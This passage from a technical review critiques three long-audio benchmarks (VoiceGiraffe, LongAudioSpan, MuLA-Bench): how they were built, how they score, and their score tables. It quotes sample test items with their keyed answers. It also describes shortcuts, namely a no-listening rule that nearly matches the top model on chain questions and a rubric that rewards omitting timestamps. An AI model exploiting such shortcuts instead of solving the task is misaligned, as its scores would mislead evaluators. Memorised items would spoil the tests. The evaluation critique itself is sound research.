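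The evidence for the human half of this contrast is very weak. If there were 373 answers, people got 35 of 67 causal questions right and 33 of 54 tracking questions. That 9-point difference is within the margin of error of about 18 points, and it would still be within the margin with three times as many answers.

The pattern among models is more reliable, but it has explanations other than memory. One is that partial knowledge helps less on tracking questions. In the e-sports example, the four options begin with three different events, so a model that knows which event came first can eliminate at least two options. But in the question about regretted purchases, the options are one, two, three and four devices, so missing one device leads to a wrong answer.

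Causal questions may also be easier to guess from their wording. Without any audio to remember, Qwen3-Omni got 38.0% of them right, compared with 27.2% of tracking questions. That gap of about 11 points is within the 4-to-20-point range the paper reports for closed models.

Also, 13 of the 17 sets of results come from captions. A model answering from captions reads a text of the whole recording, so it doesn't have to retain any sound. Poor memory for audio therefore can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro, using its own captions, scored 85.2% on causal order but 69.6% on tracking. The model may have had trouble combining entries from a long text, or the captions may have left out passing remarks, which matter more for a count than for the order of major events.

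Changing the model that reads the captions tests the claim more directly, because the captions stay the same:

| Captions written by | Causal order, same model | Causal order, GPT-5.2 | Tracking, same model | Tracking, GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 45.6 | 69.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.4 | 46.8 | 70.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 76.4 | 42.8 | 56.8 | 55.2 |
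| Audio Flamingo 3 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 40.4 | 33.6 |
| MiMo-Audio | 40.4 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 50.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.0 | 39.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 |

With GPT-5.2 as the reader, tracking scored higher for 10 of the 13 sets of captions. The same captions can therefore produce either pattern, so the pattern cannot depend only on what a model extracted from the audio.

The paper suggests that strong reasoning models have better long-context memory than audio-language models. This could be true for some open models, such as MiMo-Audio. GPT-5.2, reading MiMo-Audio's captions, answered twice as many tracking questions correctly as MiMo-Audio did. But GPT-5.2 didn't improve tracking for the four closed models. On average, their tracking scores fell by 4 points and their causal scores by 30. The pattern therefore reversed because GPT-5.2 did badly on causal order.

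It is unclear why GPT-5.2 did so badly. Its causal scores stayed between 38% and 47% for all 13 sets of captions, including those from Phi-4-Multimodal, which were almost useless for other tasks. Qwen3-Omni did about as well with no audio or captions. GPT-5.2's temporal localization scores are odd too. It got 84.0% with MiMo-Audio's captions but only 32.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although Gemini itself got 79.6% with the same text. The prompt or the timestamp format may have caused problems in some runs. If so, the reversal is weak evidence about memory either way.

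Hsu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Omni on only the annotated evidence for each question, up to a limit of two minutes, instead of the whole recording. Its causal score rose from 48.4% to 69.2%, but its tracking score rose only from 45.6% to 51.6%. The small gain in tracking suggests that forgetting over the hour isn't the main reason tracking is hard. The two-minute limit weakens the test, though, because tracking evidence probably averages about five minutes, so the model often won't have received all of it.

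None of this shows that models have good memory for long audio, because VoiceGiraffe doesn't separate memory from the ability to find, hear and count events. To separate them, a benchmark would need to ask about the same events while varying the time between them.

### Models that helped build the test

Gemini and Qwen models built VoiceGiraffe, and those two families also score highest on it. The captions could favor them, because Gemini could only write questions about things the Qwen models had described. The answer key could also favor them, because a model may interpret events the same way as another model in its family, even when that interpretation is wrong.

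This kind of bias occurs in text benchmarks. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score by the average for all seven. This ratio was higher on tests the model had written itself than on human-written tests, by 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding. Wrong answers in the key accounted for about 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. The choice of topics and the style of the questions accounted for the rest.

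*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model favors itself when it writes a test and when it also grades it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and then translated them into English. When an independent metric graded the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. VoiceGiraffe's multiple-choice format doesn't need a model to grade answers, so only the smaller bias, from writing the test, applies, along with any errors in the answer key.

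Human review should have removed some of those errors, but it can't restore what the captions missed. For LongCap's benchmark, Tian and colleagues had people correct captions drafted by Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, and these reviewers added, removed or changed 58% of the descriptive entries for short clips and 91% for long recordings. These figures suggest that a benchmark built from model-drafted captions will leave out a lot of what a careful listener would notice. They are not error rates for VoiceGiraffe, because LongCap's captions were more detailed than VoiceGiraffe's questions require and many entries needed a specialist.

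The results show little sign that Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus gained a large advantage from sharing mistakes with the captions. Such an advantage should show up in questions about sounds and voices, but when both models answered from their own captions, Qwen scored about 3 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on each of these tasks, which is within the margin of error. Its 92.0% on temporal localization is harder to attribute to bias, because software fixed the clips' positions before any model described them. The comparison on whole recordings doesn't help test for bias, because there are doubts about Gemini's runs.

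The case for a Gemini advantage is stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored GPT-5.2 on 12 of 13 sets of captions, and on causal order its answers matched the key far more often than people's did. But it doesn't seem to pick the right options from their wording alone, because with Phi-4-Multimodal's captions it scored only 29.8% on multi-hop questions, close to chance. Answers from other developers' models also match the key fairly often. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 77.2% on causal order from whole recordings, and Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 scored 64.4% from its own captions.

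Gemini 3.1 Pro may still interpret a caption the way Gemini 3.0 did when it wrote the questions. Causal questions are the most vulnerable to this because deciding which events led to an outcome takes more judgment than recalling a fact. Reviewers who could see the intended answer approved every causal question, but people who took the test chose that answer only about half the time.

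## LongAudioSpan: planted sounds and linked questions

VoiceGiraffe's questions can only cover what a captioning model described. The same is true of two-thirds of the questions in LongAudioSpan, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026. For the other third, the team edited the recordings, for example by adding birdsong at two points in a talk about business software, so the team knows what happens and when without relying on a model's description.

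Huang and colleagues collected 360 recordings, half in English and half in Chinese, lasting from 10 minutes to 2.7 hours. They are divided equally into three tiers: short (10–30 minutes, averaging 16), medium (30–60 minutes, averaging 42) and long (over an hour, averaging 90 minutes). Each recording also has an edited copy, making 720 files and about 600 hours of audio. A model answers three questions about each recording's natural content, once by choosing among four options and once in its own words. It also answers three linked multiple-choice questions about the edited copy. Counting the two answer formats separately, there are 3,240 questions.

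Each set has three questions, one each on what the team calls perception, understanding and reasoning. A perception question about a 73-minute recording asks which sound can be heard during a pause to fix the internet connection, and the evidence lasts 11 seconds. A reasoning question about a 10-minute match asks how the commentators connect a Bulgarian pair's pedigree with their later play, and the evidence is two passages about four minutes apart.

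### How captions limit the natural questions

The team first turned each recording into a long structured caption. Speech recognition software produced a timestamped transcript, and a language model divided it into segments of up to about five minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then described the voices, surroundings and other sounds in each segment, and a language model noted links between segments, such as a later passage that refines an earlier claim. Qwen3.7-Plus wrote questions from the caption and cited the entries that supported each answer.

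If Gemini missed a cough at minute 70, no question can be about it. Captions can also describe things that never happened, so another model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, checked every cited entry against the audio. In one construction run, only 69% of perception questions passed, compared with about 90% of the others. Some rejected questions were probably about invented sounds, but others may have been about real sounds that Qwen3-Omni-Flash couldn't detect. If so, this step removes some of the hardest listening questions.

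### The solver filter, the critic and the reviewers

Next, a language model tries to answer each question with three different amounts of information, and makes three attempts with each:

| What the solver receives | When the team discards the question | Share discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and options | more than one correct attempt | 37% |
| The same plus the transcript | three correct attempts | 41% |
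| The same plus the full caption | the solver can't answer it | 12% |

A question that passes this filter should depend on something in the sound that isn't in the words. Only about 8% of the candidate questions passed both this filter and the check against the audio.

Three attempts are too few to make the filter strict. If the attempts are independent, a question that the solver guesses correctly 40% of the time has a 65% chance of passing the first test. A question that it answers correctly from the transcript 60% of the time has a 78% chance of passing the second test.

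When a question fails one of these two tests, a critic model works out how the solver found the answer and stores a lesson for the question writer. For example, the correct option shouldn't be the only one that repeats the question's wording, and all the wrong options should be plausible. As the lessons accumulated, the share of questions that passed the solver rose from roughly 8% to 12%.

When every option is plausible, more than one can be defensible. One question asks why a tutorial covers color management before color-grading tools. The answer marked correct is that this creates a consistent baseline for later adjustments, but another option is that it makes later refinements easier to judge across matched shots. Someone who had followed the tutorial closely could choose either.

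People then reviewed every remaining question and accepted it, made a small correction or rejected it. They saw the marked answer and timestamps for the part of the recording to play. This makes it practical to review 90-minute recordings, but it is a weak check on a question such as when the narrator first says "HDR", because an earlier mention would be outside the part the reviewer plays. Huang and colleagues report no human score, so it is unclear how often people would choose the marked answer without having seen it.

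### Planting events

The team edited recordings by adding a sound, obscuring a passage with silence or noise, or changing a passage's volume or speed. The added sounds cover 62 categories, from animal calls to alarms. An audio generator produced them from text prompts, so none are stock recordings that a model might have memorized. For each recording, the team excluded any category of sound that could already occur in it. Each edit appears at one to three places, always during speech and away from the beginning and end of the recording.

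Software applied the edits, so their number and positions are known exactly. But this guarantees the answer to only the first question in each set of three. The second and third are about the surrounding speech, and their answers still come from captions. Planted sounds are probably easier to notice than many natural ones. They are 6–10 decibels louder than the audio around them, the question names the sound, and some are out of place, such as birdsong in a talk about business software.

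### Scoring a chain of three questions

Huang and colleagues call the three linked questions a chain. In the birdsong example, which Hsu and colleagues print in full, the edited recording lasts 40.8 minutes and contains the same 6.5-second clip at 9:36 and 30:09. The questions are:

1. How many times does the birdsong occur, and roughly where is the first? The options combine one or two occurrences with 9:39 or 30:12. The correct answer is two, with the first near 9:39.
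2. What are people talking about at the first occurrence? The options describe four passages, including a list of an AI assistant's features and a discussion of editing video transcripts.
3. How does that passage relate to the rest of the recording? One option is that it contradicts an earlier product announcement, and another is that a later section on working with the assistant expands on it.

A model needs the place from the first question to answer the second properly, and the passage from the second to answer the third. The score therefore counts correct answers only up to the first mistake:

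chain score = (c₁ + c₁c₂ + c₁c₂c₃) / 3,

where each c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gets the first two questions right and the third wrong scores 2/3. One that misses only the first scores zero.

A model that guesses at random gets the first question right with probability 1/4, the first two with probability 1/16, and all three with probability 1/64. Its expected score is

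(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64) / 3 = 7/64, or 10.9%.

The best audio model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, scored 29.0%. Most of the open models scored close to chance, which for 360 chains is usually between about 8.7% and 13.1%, so small differences at this level mean little. Voxtral-Mini, for example, scored 5.6% on the short recordings and 18.3% on the long ones, although it received only the first 40 minutes of each.

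The first question is also easier to guess than it looks. Hsu and colleagues tried a rule that needs no listening. It chooses the earlier time if the question asks about the first occurrence and the later time otherwise, and it always chooses the smaller count. The rule was right 47.2% of the time on half of the chains, close to the 47.8% that Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored on the full set. It fails on the birdsong chain, where the larger count is correct, but the smaller count is correct in about two-thirds of chains. When Qwen3-Omni answered the other two questions from the minute of audio around the chosen time, the chain score was 35.7%, higher than that of any audio model in the original results. There is no sign that those models used such a rule, since GPT-5.4 scored only 10.4% without audio, but a model trained on similar chains might learn it.

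Huang and colleagues argue that models often guess the answers to later questions. Across the five closed models, accuracy on the second question was 48.1% when the first answer was right and 44.9% when it was wrong. They describe the cases with a wrong first answer as ones where the model never located the event, but a wrong count also makes the first answer wrong. A model that detected only the first burst of birdsong would choose "one, near 9:39" and score zero for the chain, but it would have located the passage the second question is about. Scoring the count and the location separately would show how often this happens.

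### Comparing audio models with text baselines

GPT-5.4 also took the test without audio, with the same three amounts of information as the solver. The percentages below are averages over the three tiers:

| System | Multiple choice | Open answers | Chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, question only | 40.9 | – | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4, transcript | 59.7 | 39.9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.4, caption | 80.2 | 56.5 | 61.4 |
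| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 74.6 | 50.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 49.4 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.3 | 54.6 | 16.4 |

(Newer models have since taken the test. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) uses it to compare Alibaba's next model with Gemini 3.8 Flash and others.)

Huang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is extracting a few relevant facts from a long, repetitive signal, before any reasoning begins. The chains support this well. A transcript barely helps because it doesn't include the birdsong, while a caption that includes the planted events raises the score from 12.6% to 61.4%, so the same text model can handle much of the reasoning once it has the facts.

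The natural questions are weaker evidence because the way the team filtered them affects the baselines. The team kept only questions that a text model had solved from the caption, which raises the caption baseline, and removed those it could reliably solve from the transcript, which lowers the transcript baseline. If the checks missed a mistake in a caption, the answer key will usually contain it too, so the caption baseline gains a point and a model that hears the recording correctly loses one. GPT-5.4 may also reason better than the audio models. Any of these could explain part of the 5.6-point gap between the caption baseline and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

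On open answers, Gemini 3 Flash scores within two points of the caption baseline, and on the long recordings it is slightly ahead, at 53.8% to 53.0%. GPT-5.4 also graded the open answers, so any bias toward its own writing would have favored the baseline.

### Longer recordings and truncated input

On multiple choice, every system except Phi-4-Multimodal, which stayed at about 34%, scored lower on the long tier than on the short one. These are the scores for the baselines, the closed models and four of the open models:

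| System | Audio received | Short | Medium | Long | Change, short to long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, question only | none | 41.1 | 41.1 | 40.6 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, transcript | none | 64.8 | 60.7 | 53.4 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.4, caption | none | 83.2 | 80.0 | 77.3 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | all | 79.2 | 74.4 | 70.3 | −8.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | all | 76.7 | 74.4 | 65.8 | −10.9 |
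| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | all | 73.9 | 71.4 | 58.9 | −15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | all | 67.5 | 64.2 | 54.7 | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | all | 65.6 | 69.2 | 64.2 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | first 80 minutes | 53.9 | 54.4 | 46.2 | −7.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | first 80 minutes | 46.9 | 46.9 | 36.4 | −10.5 |
| MOSS-Audio, thinking | first 50 minutes | 52.2 | 52.8 | 38.6 | −13.6 |
| Audio Flamingo Next | first 30 minutes | 46.1 | 43.6 | 37.2 | −8.9 |

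The five closed models, which received complete recordings, dropped by an average of 9.8 points. This is between the drops of the two text baselines that had the recording's content. Each tier has 360 questions, so the margin of error on a single drop is about 6 points, and these results can't show that length hurts audio models more than a text model. The tiers also contain different recordings and questions. Some of the decline probably comes from having more sound or text to search.

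Truncation explains much of the drop in the open models' scores. Qwen3-Omni and Baichuan received the short and medium recordings in full, and their multiple-choice scores didn't drop between those two tiers, although the average length rose from 16 to 42 minutes. Their scores dropped only on the long tier, where recordings can exceed the 80-minute limit. MOSS-Audio, which received most or all of each medium recording, shows the same pattern. Audio Flamingo Next received only about a third of an average long recording. But truncation can't be the only cause, because Qwen3-Omni's score on open answers fell from 31.3% to 24.3% between the short and medium tiers, where it received every recording in full.

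Distance between pieces of evidence doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Hsu and colleagues count 133 natural questions whose evidence spans at least half the recording, compared with 31 in VoiceGiraffe. In the half of the benchmark that they used for testing, Qwen3-Omni with timestamped audio answered about 76% of these wide-span natural questions correctly, compared with 52% of the others. Many wide-span questions are probably about the general course of a recording, so missing one passage matters less.

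### Choosing a time and stating one

Each open question has a list of criteria for grading the answer. Essential criteria cover the answer itself and have a weight of 1, while supporting criteria cover details that back it up and have a weight of 0.5. The judge gives the content a score σ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the timing a score τ of 1 if the stated time is within five seconds of the reference range, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the weighted average

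rubric score = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is its score. An essential criterion uses either σ or τ. A supporting criterion with a reference time uses (σ + τ)/2, or zero if the content is wrong. If the answer gives no time, it uses σ alone.

This last rule rewards models for leaving out timestamps. A correct supporting detail scores 1 with the right time, 0.5 with the wrong time and 1 with no time, so adding a timestamp can only lower its score, though a partly correct detail does gain from a correct time. Together, four of the closed models scored 42.5% on supporting criteria and 52.9% when only content was counted, so they would have scored about 10 points higher on these criteria if they had ignored the instruction to cite timestamps.

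Essential timing criteria don't have this loophole, and on questions about when something happens, the closed models' open-ended answers scored only 53% as high as their multiple-choice answers. Scores on counting questions were low in both formats.

One question asks when the first customer testimonial begins in a recording that lasts 10 minutes and 27 seconds. The options are 6:42, 8:12, 8:24 and 9:10, and all five closed models chose the correct 8:12. Without the options, they gave these times:

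| Model | Time stated | Nearest option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1:14 | 6:42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4:55 | 6:42 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 5:28 | 6:42 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 8:31 | 8:24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8:44 | 8:24 |

All five open answers scored zero. But two of the models quoted the testimonial's opening sentence, so they had found the right event.

One explanation for this example is that checking a time is easier than producing one. With "8:12" in the question, a model can look for what happens around that point and compare it with the description. To state the time, it has to find the event first and then convert its position into minutes and seconds, the step where An and colleagues' model failed on times outside its training range. This explanation fits this example better than the idea that the models roughly know the time and choose the closest option. They may do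 that on other questions, but here it would have led every model to a wrong answer.

Models may also guess from the options. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Omni answered 43.8% of the multiple-choice timing questions correctly without audio, and 38.8% with the whole recording and written timestamps. With only 80 questions, that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the audio helped. A weaker model may therefore choose the correct option without recognizing the time.

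The five-second tolerance makes the gap look larger. Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash's answer of 8:31 is 19 seconds late and scores the same as an answer of 1:14, though it would be much more useful to someone looking for the testimonial. As in BLAB, a fixed tolerance also excludes more answers if timing errors grow with recording length. For the four closed models other than Gemini 3 Flash, the share of correct times fell from 42% on short recordings to 23% on long ones, while the share of wrong times rose from 46% to 67%. Gemini 3 Flash's timing accuracy stayed about the same on all three tiers, so the decline isn't inevitable.

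The two formats also give different results on other kinds of question. Huang and colleagues compared each model's multiple-choice and open answers to the same questions. The closed models' open answers averaged 53.8% on questions they got right in multiple choice and 34.1% on those they got wrong. In 19% of cases, a model chose correctly but its open answer scored 20% or less. In 6%, a model chose wrongly but its open answer scored at least 80%. On one summary question, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four of them picked a more dramatic option in multiple choice.

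### Why Gemini 3.1 Pro scores so differently on VoiceGiraffe

With whole recordings, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better on LongAudioSpan than on *VoiceGiraffe*. Other models' scores help to narrow down the reasons:

| Model | LongAudioSpan | VoiceGiraffe, whole recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 68.1 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 46.6 |
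| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 40.5 |

(Qwen3-Omni's VoiceGiraffe score comes from Hsu and colleagues. They also reran the model on LongAudioSpan and got 54.8%, so a different set-up changed that score by about 3 points.)

The three Qwen models each score about the same on both benchmarks, so VoiceGiraffe isn't simply harder. Only the Gemini models score lower on VoiceGiraffe, by 16 and 32 points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the descriptions of sounds and voices for LongAudioSpan, while Qwen models wrote VoiceGiraffe's captions. This could have given Gemini an advantage on the first benchmark and a disadvantage on the second. But Gemini scores slightly below Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus on LongAudioSpan, and it scores 75.1% on VoiceGiraffe when it works from its own captions, which shows that it can answer most of the questions.

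Thinking mode, which was on for LongAudioSpan and off for VoiceGiraffe, may account for part of the gap. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.3% on LongAudioSpan with thinking off, so a Gemini model can answer most questions about long recordings without it.

The time format could matter too. VoiceGiraffe gives times in seconds, such as 2514 to 2544, while LongAudioSpan uses minutes and seconds. But only 250 of VoiceGiraffe's 1,500 questions ask for a time, and answering all of them correctly would have raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's total only to 51.7%.

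On three of VoiceGiraffe's six tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the whole recording than Qwen3-Omni did with no audio at all:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole recording | Qwen3-Omni, no audio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal localization | 32.8 | 34.0 |
| Sound events | 33.5 | 35.5 |
| Causal order | 36.4 | 38.0 |

The most likely explanation is a technical problem, such as part of the audio not reaching the model. It must have received some audio, because it answered 53.0% of the questions about what people said correctly, well above the 32.0% that Qwen3-Omni got without audio. Trouble with long input is a less likely explanation, because it should also have appeared on LongAudioSpan, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.8% on recordings averaging 90 minutes.

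Results on other benchmarks also suggest that 40.5% is the outlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus score less than half a point apart on open questions in *MuLA-Bench*. On *OmniMemBench* (2026), which tests memory over long histories of mixed media, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.750 with inputs of about 128,000 tokens, well ahead of both Qwen3.5-Omni models.

Gemini models can still become much less accurate as recordings get longer. In *PlanRAG-Audio* (2026), a Gemini model's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 74% at 10 minutes to 59% at an hour and 35% at five hours. But for Gemini 3.1 Pro at around an hour, LongAudioSpan's scores are more believable than VoiceGiraffe's. To test both explanations, researchers could check that the model can answer simple questions about the end of each recording, then rerun VoiceGiraffe with thinking on.

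## MuLA-Bench: separating recall, timing and hearing in 16 languages

Researchers at Alibaba and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, released *MuLA-Bench* in September 2026. Its questions are about sounds that were already in the recordings, such as a laugh or a burst of applause, whereas LongAudioSpan planted sounds so that the position of each would be known. MuLA-Bench has 5,038 questions on 1,769 recordings, which total 1,378 hours and cover 16 languages and eight domains, from news to religion. The median recording lasts 36.8 minutes.

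The questions have no answer options. They belong to four tasks (facts, reasoning, timing and long-range retrieval), and the team scores each task separately for speech and for other sounds. This helps show whether a model failed to recall something, hear it, or say when it happened.

### Why only the speech questions are balanced

MuLA-Bench includes 3,840 questions about what people say, with 30 for each of the 128 combinations of language and domain: eight on facts, eight on reasoning, seven on timing and seven on long-range retrieval. Without this balance, a language could look hard only because more of its questions were of the harder types. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 89.8% of the questions about spoken facts and 41.0% of those about the timing of speech. Suppose it had these same accuracies in two languages, but timing made up 20% of the questions in one and 40% in the other,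 with facts making up the rest. It would score about 80% in the first and 70% in the second.

The other 1,198 questions are about sounds, and their number depends on what the team found in the recordings. A lecture may contain no applause or music, and the team could have filled such gaps only by planting sounds or translating questions from another language. But the counts don't show how common sounds are, because the team aimed for at most ten questions per combination. Thirty-nine combinations have fewer than ten questions, 75 have exactly ten, and 14 have more.

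The sound questions are also unevenly divided among tasks, with 867 on facts, 122 on reasoning, 112 on timing and 97 on long-range retrieval. This imbalance exaggerates the overall gap between speech and sounds, because facts about sounds are especially hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.1% on speech and 26.6% on sounds. If the sound questions had the same mix of tasks as the speech questions, it would have scored about 43% on sounds, reducing the gap from 45 points to 29. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 25 points to 13.

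### From evidence to questions

The team located the evidence before writing any questions. For speech, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted self-contained facts from timestamped subtitles, usually 8 to 15 facts per ten minutes. Software matched each fact to the subtitle line that supports it and discarded weak matches. GPT-5.6 Sol then planned each question around one fact or several related ones.

Subtitles are little help with sounds, so the team used TimeAudio, an audio-language model trained to time events, to propose sounds in every 20-second window of a recording. A scoring rule selected up to 12 windows, favoring distinctive sounds such as laughter over breathing and background noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro then processed each selected window twice. It first listed the sounds it detected without being given TimeAudio's label, so the label couldn't influence the list. It then received the label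 and kept, changed or deleted it. Gemini could use the video to identify a sound's source, but the sound had to be audible.

Twelve windows total four minutes, about 11% of the median recording. The questions therefore cover a selection of prominent sounds, and none can be about a faint sound that TimeAudio missed.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each question from the evidence without writing an answer. In a separate call with no access to the first, the model answered the question from the evidence. This can expose a question that makes sense only to someone who knows the intended answer. But because the same model made both calls, it could misread the evidence in the same way twice.

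The team discarded questions that a model could answer from their wording alone. Among questions about sounds, it also discarded those on facts, timing and long-range retrieval if the full transcript revealed the answer. It discarded reasoning questions about sounds only if the speech around the sound stated the conclusion, so a model may be able to answer some of them by combining remarks from elsewhere in the recording.

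This could explain why six of the ten models tested did better at reasoning about sounds than at reasoning about speech. MOSS-Audio scored 41.0% on sound reasoning and 11.3% on speech reasoning, although it correctly answered only 9.3% of the questions about sound facts. A model that identifies so few sounds is probably getting many of its answers from the speech, or from what usually makes people laugh or clap.

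Finally, one expert per language reviewed every question, listened to the relevant passage and corrected the times. The experts kept over 90% of the candidates. As in LongAudioSpan, they could see the proposed answer, and there is no human score.

GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the models' answers as right or wrong. A list missing one required item counts as wrong. Human graders agreed with it on 114 of 117 sampled answers.

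### A single late fact can count as long-range

If the pieces of evidence for a question about speech come t₁, …, tₘ seconds into the recording, the question counts as long-range when

min tᵢ ≥ 600 or max tᵢ − min tᵢ ≥ 600.

So either all the evidence comes after the first ten minutes, or it spans at least ten minutes. One remark at minute 12 is enough. In a recording of median length, 73% of the running time comes after minute 10, so most single facts would qualify. The category includes some long-range dependencies, but a high score mainly shows that a model can retrieve information from well into a recording. (The long-range questions about sounds don't have to follow this rule.)

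These are the scores in percent. Facts are split into speech and sounds, while the last two columns combine them:

| Model | Overall | Spoken facts | Sound facts | Timing | Long-range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.4 | 90.3 | 48.8 | 66.7 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.1 | 91.4 | 46.5 | 66.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3 | 89.8 | 17.1 | 39.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 60.9 | 84.3 | 35.2 | 40.6 | 80.2 |
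| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 56.9 | 82.0 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 46.6 | 72.2 | 19.4 | 27.7 | 65.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 34.0 | 53.2 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.9 | 45.7 | 7.7 | 11.1 | 34.0 |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 13.6 | 25.8 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 17.7 |
| MOSS-Audio | 13.5 | 18.7 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 17.4 |

The team reports that, of the four tasks, all ten models had their highest average score on long-range retrieval. But 46% of the fact questions are about sounds, which lowers the average for facts. On speech alone, every model did better on ordinary facts than on long-range questions. The difference was small for the strongest models. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, scored 90.3% on spoken facts and 85.6% on long-range questions about speech.

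### Gemini 3.1 Pro recalls speech but misses sounds

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.8% on spoken facts, less than two points below the best score, but 17.1% on sound facts, about a third of Gemini 3.8 Flash's score. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 609 more questions correctly overall, and sound facts (275) and timing (273) account for 90% of that lead.

Short-clip benchmarks would not have predicted such a low score. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 open models on tasks from six existing benchmarks. Gemini scored 75.3% on questions about properties of a whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion or the scene, while the open models averaged 46.7%. To measure how much the sound contributed, they replaced each recording with a synthetic voice reading its transcript. Gemini scored 27.7 points higher with the original recordings, so it was using information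 in the sound as well as the words.

Those questions had answer options, and a speaker's emotion often lasts for a whole clip, while a laugh is over in a second or two. *MuLA-Bench* allows a closer comparison because the team kept only sounds that Gemini 3.1 Pro had confirmed in short windows. Gemini had help from the video and TimeAudio's labels, but a general inability to recognize such sounds probably isn't the main reason it missed 83% of these questions in full recordings. It may have had trouble finding the right moment, or its representation of a long recording may have lost brief sounds. Asking the same questions about only the 20-second windows would help distinguish these explanations.

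In one Portuguese recording, the correct answer was a man's laugh at about 33:48. Four models identified laughter, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reported victory music from the game *Final Fantasy*.

A model can also use a sound without being able to name it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.1% on long-range questions about sounds, and Doubao scored 79.4% on these but only 33.9% on factual questions about sounds. Some of the long-range questions may use a sound mainly to locate something else.

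### Putting events in order and giving their times

The timing questions ask either for the order of events or for the time of one event, which must be correct to within three seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.6% on order and 22.9% on times, Doubao 48.7% and 8.1%, and Muse Spark 26.4% and 1.1%. Part of this gap comes from guessing, because a random guess is right half the time for the order of two events but almost never for a time.

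Models often found an event but gave the wrong time. One question in Turkish required models to say when the stitch count in a craft tutorial rises from 63 to 69. The correct time is 16:06, but several models that identified the change placed it at 15:57, 16:26 or 14:32.

Order and exact time may depend on different mechanisms inside a model. Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, studied Audio Flamingo Next, MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, the three open models in the table above. They found that a model's internal representation of an event's name, such as "footsteps", also contains the event's rough position in time. They altered this representation to shift the position earlier or later. This flipped the model's answer about which of two events came first in 71% to 84% of cases where the original answer conflicted with the new position. The same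 alteration didn't reliably change the start time the model gave for an event.

The rough position also followed an event's relative place in the recording more closely than its time in seconds. In 30-second recordings, Primus and Widmer could recover an event's position from this representation with an average error of about 3.5 to 4 seconds, or 12–13% of the recording. If the same proportion held for an hour, the error would be seven or eight minutes. That would be small enough to order two events half an hour apart, but far too large to give a time to within three seconds. This extrapolation is speculative, though it fits the median error of nearly five minutes that Kutsakov and colleagues measured for Qwen3-Omni in long meetings.

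Even on clips of 15 to 30 seconds, the three models' stated start times were off by an average of 2.0 to 6.5 seconds. So a three-second tolerance is already demanding for them, before longer recordings make the task harder.

### Accuracy by evidence position

To test whether later evidence is harder to use, the team grouped questions by when their earliest evidence occurs and averaged the scores of eight models (all except Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo Next). Across the four groups, which ranged from 0–10 minutes to 60–120 minutes, long-range accuracy stayed between 64.0% and 69.7%, but timing accuracy fell from 44.4% to 23.2%.

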